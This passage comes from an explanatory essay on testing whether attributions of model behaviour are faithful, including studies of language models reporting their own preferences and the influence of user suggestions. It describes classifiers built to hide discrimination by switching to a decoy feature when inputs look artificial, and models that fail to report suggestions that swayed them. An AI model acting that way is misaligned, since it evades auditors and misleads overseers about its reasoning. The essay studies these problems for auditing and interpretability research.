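The first mistake is to treat human explanations as if they were the model's, which Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against. Ju and colleagues trained a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, then deleted the questions. The model still gave the same answer in 64% of cases, so a correct attribution might give the question little weight.

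The second mistake is forgetting that a perturbation test is itself an attribution method. A test that deletes one word and records the fall in the output has computed that word's single-removal score. An attribution that does well on the test resembles these scores, but it may still not be faithful.

To show the effect, Ju and colleagues compared three methods on a classifier of film-review sentences. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn. Marg averages over likely replacements for the word. HEDGE scores a span of text after replacing the other words with a neutral padding symbol. The table shows the methods' results on three versions of one perturbation test, where higher is better.

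| Method | Delete important words | Replace important words with likely alternatives | Pad unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method does best on the version of the test that most resembles it. The last column is weaker evidence for this than the other two, because padding the unimportant words tests a different claim, that the important words are sufficient. The first two columns test the same claim with different edits, and the best method still differs between them.

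The third trap is in stability tests, which count an attribution method as unreliable if its scores change when someone rewords the input slightly, even though the model may have changed what it relies on. Ju and colleagues used a model that first selects 20% of the words and then classifies from those alone, so they could see which words it used. They replaced up to 10% of the words in each sentence with synonyms and kept only changes that left the prediction the same. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version where the model selected none of the same words as before.

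Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use perturbation tests to compare methods quantitatively. Their results don't show that the tests measure nothing about the model.

The fall in the output after a deletion is a fact about the model, and it is the right known score for someone who wants to know what deletion does. But the results show that the method that does best under one kind of edit isn't necessarily the most faithful in general. The same is true of the method with the lowest RMSE against removal scores, because those scores also come from one kind of edit.

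### AXE and other tests without known scores

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) reject both comparison with known scores and perturbation tests. Like Akhavan Rahnama, they object to benchmarks that use a linear model's coefficients as the known scores for every case. They add that measures of rank and sign can't distinguish a model with weights (0.7, 0.3) from one with weights (0.99, 0.01).

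RMSE can distinguish them. For an attribution of (0.6, 0.4), it is 0.1 against the first model's weights and 0.39 against the second's.

Their objection to perturbation tests is harder to answer. Suppose a model outputs 1 when $x_1$ is above zero and 0 otherwise, and we explain a case with $x_1 = 2$. Small changes leave $x_1$ above zero, so the test detects no effect. Changes large enough to alter the output are more likely to produce inputs unlike any in the data.

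Their alternative, AXE, measures how well the features with the largest absolute scores predict the model's output. For each case, it takes the top $n$ features and finds the $k$ nearest cases in the dataset, using only those features. It then predicts the model's output for the original case from the model's outputs for these neighbours. AXE is the share of cases where this prediction matches the model's actual output.

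Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models designed to hide discrimination. These models use a protected feature, such as race or sex, on real cases but switch to a harmless decoy feature when an input looks artificial. LIME and SHAP query the model on artificial inputs, so they report the decoy. The researchers wrote some explanations naming the protected feature and others naming a decoy, then checked which ones each measure scored as better.

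AXE rated the correct explanations higher in all ten comparisons. A test that perturbs the most important feature failed in three, and one that perturbs the unimportant features failed in seven. AXE has a natural advantage here because it uses only real cases, which never trigger the behaviour that distorts the other tests' results.

AXE uses only the dataset, the model's outputs on it and the attribution. That is an advantage, but it is also AXE's main weakness as a measure of faithfulness. AXE measures which features predict the output, and the model may not rely on those features. If two features are always equal in the data, AXE gives the same result whether the attribution names the one the model uses or the one it ignores.

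AXE also ignores the scores' signs and amounts, so reversing every sign or tripling every score doesn't change its result. Its results also need to be compared with chance, because if a model approves 90% of applicants, neighbours chosen by an irrelevant feature will predict its output correctly about 90% of the time. In the discrimination tests, the false explanations scored between 0.68 and 0.77.

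AXE scores for a single case can be very coarse. For one diabetes prediction, Rawal and colleagues use five neighbours and report scores of 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for Integrated Gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for the gradient. Each step of 0.2 is one neighbour, which is little basis for choosing between methods. The version of AXE they present also works only with yes-or-no outputs, and they restrict it to tabular data.

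Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, also perturb features, but they check relationships between scores and output changes instead of comparing scores with known ones. For example, shifting a feature with a higher score should change the output more than shifting one with a lower score by the same amount. They tested SHAP and LIME on the most accurate of 85 models for each of two datasets.

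| Measure | SHAP, housing | LIME, housing | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between scores and output changes | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.290 | 0.313 |
| Cases where the top two scores were out of proportion | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random scores have a rank correlation of about zero, so both methods capture some of the order. Spieker and colleagues conclude that the amounts are poorly calibrated.

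Part of that failure may come from a mismatch in units. In the earlier linear example, $3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$, the exact Shapley values were (3, 0, 2). Shifting each feature by 0.1 changes the output by 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. The first feature's score is 1.5 times the third's, but its effect on the output is 3 times as large, and the second feature, which scored zero, has the second-largest effect. An exact attribution would therefore fail the test. LIME's coefficients are closer to slopes, which could be why it did better on the housing data.

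### What the attribution claims

Shanklin and colleagues instead conclude from the disagreement between tests that faithfulness is incompletely specified. An explanation must describe the model accurately, but a list of scores doesn't specify what about the model it describes. People can read the list as a prediction of output changes, a ranking of features or a selection of the most important ones, and each reading leads to a different test.

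In their account, a complete specification states which inputs to compare, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. They express eight existing tests in this form, including infidelity, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and insertion. They say the intended use of the explanation has to justify these choices, which account for the differences between the tests.

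Their main case is a loan refusal. US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley values measured from an approved applicant. The bank's researchers illustrated this with a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the refused applicant fell short of approval. It seems right to choose the baseline according to the notice's purpose, as they do.

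Correct attributions are harder to settle when features interact. In one example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds from correcting it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
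| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gave two reasons based on the Shapley values would name missed payments and enquiries. It would not prompt the applicant to check the record of credit use, although correcting an error there would help more than correcting either named factor. The exact Shapley values have an RMSE of 1.41 when compared with the effects of correcting one factor at a time.

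Single corrections aren't always the better choice. If either factor alone is enough to trigger a penalty, both get zero, as with the earlier model $\max(x_1, x_2)$. Shanklin and colleagues accept that using the notice identifies competing considerations here but doesn't supply a rule.

Their account still explains more than the alternatives. Like Ju and colleagues, they hold that no single perturbation test should be the standard, but their account allows a definite answer once someone has stated the claim.

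A lender could choose whichever specification makes its explanations look best. Stating the claim, the baseline and the test before computing any results would make that harder. An applicant or auditor could then dispute the specification as well as the figures.

### Behaviour and internal computation

All these tests judge an attribution by the model's inputs and outputs. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge a rival view that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it. Input scores can't meet that standard by themselves, however accurate they are.

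Two small networks show why. Each has one hidden unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, which outputs $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$f(x) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad h(x) = x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

Both networks return the larger of their two inputs for every pair. So they have the same Shapley values and single-removal scores, and any attribution has the same infidelity for both. An attribution with zero RMSE for one network also has zero RMSE for the other.

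At the input (3, 1), both networks output 3. The hidden unit in the first network outputs 2, and switching it off lowers the network's output to 1. Switching off the hidden unit in the second network has no effect because it already outputs 0. No score for $x_1$ or $x_2$ contains this information, so a researcher has to intervene inside the network to get it.

Whether this is a defect depends on what someone wants to explain. If two networks give the same result for every loan application, an applicant has no reason to care which one the lender uses. An engineer who plans to remove or retrain part of a network does need to know which one it is, because the same edit can affect the two differently.

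Evidence from inside the model can also matter to people who care only about its behaviour, since nobody can test every input. The models that hid discrimination behaved normally on one kind of input and differently on another. Ju and colleagues argue that such attacks depend on treating the model as a black box and fail when people know its structure. An auditor who could inspect the network might find the component that detects artificial inputs, even if every attribution tested had a low error.

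## Applying the comparison to language models

A large language model has billions of weights and no readable formula, so researchers get known scores by controlling part of its training or prompt. They can train the model to have particular preferences, teach it invented facts that appear only in documents they wrote, or remove a piece of information from its prompt.

RMSE is rare in these studies because it needs two lists of numbers in the same units. The known scores are often yes or no, and the attributions may be on a scale specific to the method that produced them. Researchers therefore usually report correlations, error rates or recall.

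### Preference weights

The RMSE check applies most closely when a model states, as numbers, how much weight it gives each attribute in a choice. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a condo, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes such as ceiling height. Each decision-maker picks whichever of two options has the higher weighted total. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per decision-maker, without showing them the weights.

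This produces three lists of weights. The target weights generated the training choices. The learned weights describe how the fine-tuned model chooses, and Plunkett and colleagues estimated them by fitting a logistic regression to 50 new choices per decision-maker. The reported weights are those the model gave, averaged over ten prompts. The model made its choices and reported its weights in separate conversations, so it couldn't infer the weights from its choices.

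| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned weights and reports by the original model, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned and reported weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned and reported weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The second row is a control, which shows that common sense about what people want in a condo can't explain the reports. For the last row, the models were trained on the correct weights for half the decision-makers and then reported the weights for the other half. The training also helped with 100 new decision-makers for whom the models had learned no special preferences. The correlation for these rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

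Using the learned weights as the known scores avoids blaming a model's report for errors in what the model learned. A model that learned the wrong preference but reported it correctly gets full credit.

The correlations don't show how far off a typical report is. RMSE could, but only if the reports and the learned weights were on the same scale. The reports run from −100 to 100, while the learned weights are changes in the log-odds of a choice. Macbeth's choices don't determine how to convert between the two scales, because they determine only the ratios between his five weights. Doubling all five would never change which condo he picks.

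Plunkett and colleagues standardised both lists before correlating them, so that each had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As with the rescaled lists earlier, an RMSE would add no information to the correlation $r$, because it would equal $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. For GPT-4o, the RMSE would be 0.96 before the training on reports and 0.72 after.

A more useful common scale is each attribute's weight divided by the sum of the absolute values of the decision-maker's weights, which preserves each weight's sign. Suppose the regression gives Macbeth weights of (2, −1, 0.5, 0, −1.5) and the model reports (60, −60, 30, 0, −50).

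| Attribute | Learned share | Reported share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square footage | 40% | 30% | −10 |
| Street noise | −20% | −30% | −10 |
| Ceiling height | 10% | 15% | +5 |
| Age of building | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Distance to shops | −30% | −25% | +5 |

Unlike the correlation of 0.96, the RMSE of 7.1 percentage points gives a reader some idea of how much to trust a statement that square footage made up 30% of the decision.

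Part of any such error would come from the known scores, because 50 choices give only rough estimates of five weights. Fitting the regression separately to each half of the choices and comparing the results would show how much error the scores contribute. The regression also assumes that the model adds up weighted attributes, and it would return five weights even if the model used only the two largest differences between the condos.

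Even a perfect match wouldn't show how the model produced its report. Plunkett and colleagues accept that fine-tuning may have taught the models to describe the preferences as a side effect of teaching them to choose, without the models introspecting at all. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring of the decision. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), however, cites an experiment in which models could describe a learned taste for risk even when training had changed only a vector added to their internal activity, and infers that such self-knowledge is at least partly introspective. But that evidence concerns one broad tendency rather than five separate weights.

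In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on the open Qwen3 models, whose internals they could examine. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, came to report its new weights with any accuracy, so good choices are not evidence of accurate reports. In a separate run with that model, the learned weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the targets after 1,000 training steps, but only about 0.25 with the reports. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included a report.

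Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models in which both models chose well but only one reported accurately. Using a method based on Integrated Gradients, they scored each part of the newly trained weights for its role in choosing and for its role in reporting. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. This is consistent with accurate reporters using some of the same mechanisms for both tasks. However, all the accurate reporters were built on the 3,000-step model and all the inaccurate ones on the 1,000-step model, so other effects of longer training could account for part of the gap.

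### Yes-or-no influence on an answer

People often suggest an answer when they ask a chatbot a question. If the chatbot agrees, they would like to know whether it would have given the same answer without the suggestion. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report this. Each prompt asked the model to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none".

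The known score comes from removing the suggestion and asking the model again four times. A suggestion is influential if the model gives the suggested answer when the suggestion is present and at most once in the four reruns without it. It is non-influential if the model doesn't adopt the suggested answer, or gives it in at least three of the reruns. The study leaves out cases where the model gives the suggested answer in exactly two reruns.

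A statement can then be wrong in two ways. An omission fails to name influential information, and a false attribution names information that made no difference. The main measure combines the two rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{omission rate} + \text{false-attribution rate}}{2}.$$

If we code yes as 1 and no as 0, RMSE is the square root of the share of statements that are wrong, which can be low even for a useless model. For Claude Opus 5.5, only about 4% of the suggestions were influential, so answering "none" every time would give an RMSE of about 0.2. These answers would have an omission rate of 100% and a false-attribution rate of zero, so their balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as for random statements.

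The researchers tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions, each with a correct suggestion and a wrong one. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. Nine of the models named only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that influenced them. GPT-5 mini named 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of the others, so its statements revealed little about which suggestions had influenced it. GPT-5.5 did best, naming 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others.

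Zhou, Sang and colleagues then trained four smaller open models with a method they call CREDIT. They collected each model's answers, used the reruns to identify the influential suggestions, corrected the final line of each answer to match, and fine-tuned each model on its corrected answers. The table shows the effect on 105 new questions.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Omissions | False attributions |
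|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

Two of the models made more false attributions after training, so it helps to see both rates. Training on shuffled labels left Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy at 0.50, so the gain didn't come from practice at writing the line. Another version trained the model to state the influence in its reasoning, which users don't see. Balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but still 0.50 in the final answer.

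A very simple rule does almost as well, so these figures need a further control. The rule names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, and its balanced accuracy is between 0.76 and 0.89. It works because models seldom give the suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. On the 1,708 questions, it beats the trained version of both DeepSeek models. But a user can already see whether the answer matches the suggestion, so a fairer test uses only matching answers. The rule is at chance on these because it names the suggestion every time. On the same answers, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.77, Qwen3-14B from 0.68 to 0.82, and the DeepSeek model built on Qwen from 0.64 to 0.74.

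The trained model still made some striking mistakes. When a user suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*, it answered J.R. Ewing and reported that it had relied on nothing. Without the suggestion, Qwen3-8B had correctly answered Bobby Ewing all four times. When asked how many houses come in a Monopoly set, the trained model gave the suggested answer of 32 and reported that it would have answered differently without the suggestion, although it had also answered 32 in every rerun without it.

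The known scores contain some errors. Annotators questioned 8 of the labels in a sample of 100 apparent mistakes. In one case, most of the reruns had produced "rain" where the suggestion was "raindrops", and the automated judge didn't count these as the same answer. When the researchers simulated new reruns, 97% to 98% of the labels stayed the same, so this kind of noise can't explain most of the models' errors.

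The training carried over only partly to other sources of information. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.79 on claims of expertise, a type not used in the training. It barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.63, on notes hidden in the system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message). A version trained only on user suggestions got worse at recognising the influence of a search tool, falling from 0.72 to 0.53.

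A yes in these known scores means that removing the information usually changes the answer. The model may still have used information scored as a no, since a suggestion can reinforce an answer the model would have given anyway. If a user and a search result both supply the same answer, removing either one may change nothing, as with the earlier model $\max(x_1, x_2)$. The study's prompts with two sources avoid this because the sources give different answers.

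An accurate statement about a suggestion's influence doesn't show that the model observed its own reasoning. Among answers that matched the suggestion, a separate classifier that saw only the question and the suggestion could often predict which suggestions were influential. Its AUROC, the chance of ranking a random influential case above a random non-influential one, was 0.78, and adding the model's statement raised it to 0.87. A model could therefore learn much of the task by recognising questions it tends to find hard. Zhou, Sang and colleagues claim that the model's self-attributions are accurate, but they don't claim that it introspects.

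Anyone who can rerun the model without the suggestion should do so when the answer matters. The researchers estimate that a single rerun recovers their labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, but this estimate is slightly too high because that rerun was one of the four used to produce the labels. The statement is more useful when someone sees only one response or has too many sources to remove one at a time.

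### Tracing a fact to training documents

Attribution can score a model's training documents instead of its inputs. The ideal known score for a document would be the change in the answer after retraining the model without it, but retraining a large model once per document takes far too much computation. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used invented facts instead in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. For their Controlled Attribution Benchmark, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents about made-up functions that always return the same value, or made-up rules for sorting objects into two queues. These facts could not have been in the model's earlier training data, so it must have learned them from the documents.

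The known score is 1 for a document that states the fact in question and 0 for any other. Most of the attribution methods compare gradients. The simplest, Grad-Dot, measures whether a training step on the document would also make the answer more likely. The methods' scores have no natural unit and can't be compared directly with the known 0s and 1s, so the benchmark uses only their order. If $N$ documents state the fact, Recall@N is the share of them that appear in the method's top $N$. With 50 facts, a random order has a Recall@N of 0.02.

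Yu and colleagues changed one property of the training documents at a time. When they raised the number of documents per function from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for a method called TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for another, EK-FAC. They also added distractors, one-line documents that copy the wording of the test question but describe a different function. The distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32.

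They traced much of the problem to averaging. Suppose a document has 200 tokens (words or parts of words), and the five that state the fact each score 8 while the rest score 0. The document's average is 0.2, so it ranks below an irrelevant document in which every token scores 0.3. Averaging only each document's ten highest scores gives 4 for the relevant document and 0.3 for the irrelevant one, so the relevant document ranks first.

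The usual training loss makes this worse. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to a token, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

Once the model has learned the fact, it predicts the key token confidently. At $p = 0.99$, the factor $1-p$ makes that token's gradient a hundredth of what it would be under the log-odds loss. Yu and colleagues therefore switched to the log-odds loss, in addition to keeping only the top tokens. The table shows Grad-Dot's recall on the functions with distractors and 50 documents per fact.

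| Loss | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds loss | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Together, the two changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods and all the settings. In the table, either change alone gives much lower recall than both combined. The best number of tokens varied with the task, and outside a benchmark there would be no known scores to use in choosing it.

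High recall here means that a method found documents containing the fact, but those documents may not have influenced the answer. BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to rare words, did well throughout because each function has a unique name. It doesn't use the model, so its ranking would be the same even if the model had learned nothing.

The distractors raise a similar doubt. Each function's distractor ends in that function's answer, and only distractors use the exact wording of the test question. Training on them could plausibly make that answer more likely after that wording. The benchmark would count a high ranking for a distractor as a mistake, even though the ranking might correctly reflect the distractor's influence.

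Whether the model learned the fact also matters. Without distractors, accuracy on the functions was 100% with five or more documents per function. On the sorting rules, it was 69% with three documents per rule, and guessing would get 50%. Low recall there may be partly because the model had learned little to trace.

Yu and colleagues tested influence directly on another benchmark, FTRACE-TREX. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. When they removed the most documents, the log-odds loss increased TRAK's drop from 8% to 40%. With both changes, Grad-Dot's drop rose from 7% to 23% and EK-FAC's from 30% to 46%. Keeping only the top tokens changed the drop by at most six points in either direction, so the large recall gains from that step may not carry over to other data.

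Retraining shows that the removed documents mattered as a group, but not which of them were necessary, or where and how the model stores what it learned. This storage can change while the model's behaviour stays much the same. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained weights from their 32-billion-parameter model layer by layer, the 3,000-step version lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the 1,000-step version, although both had learned to choose well.
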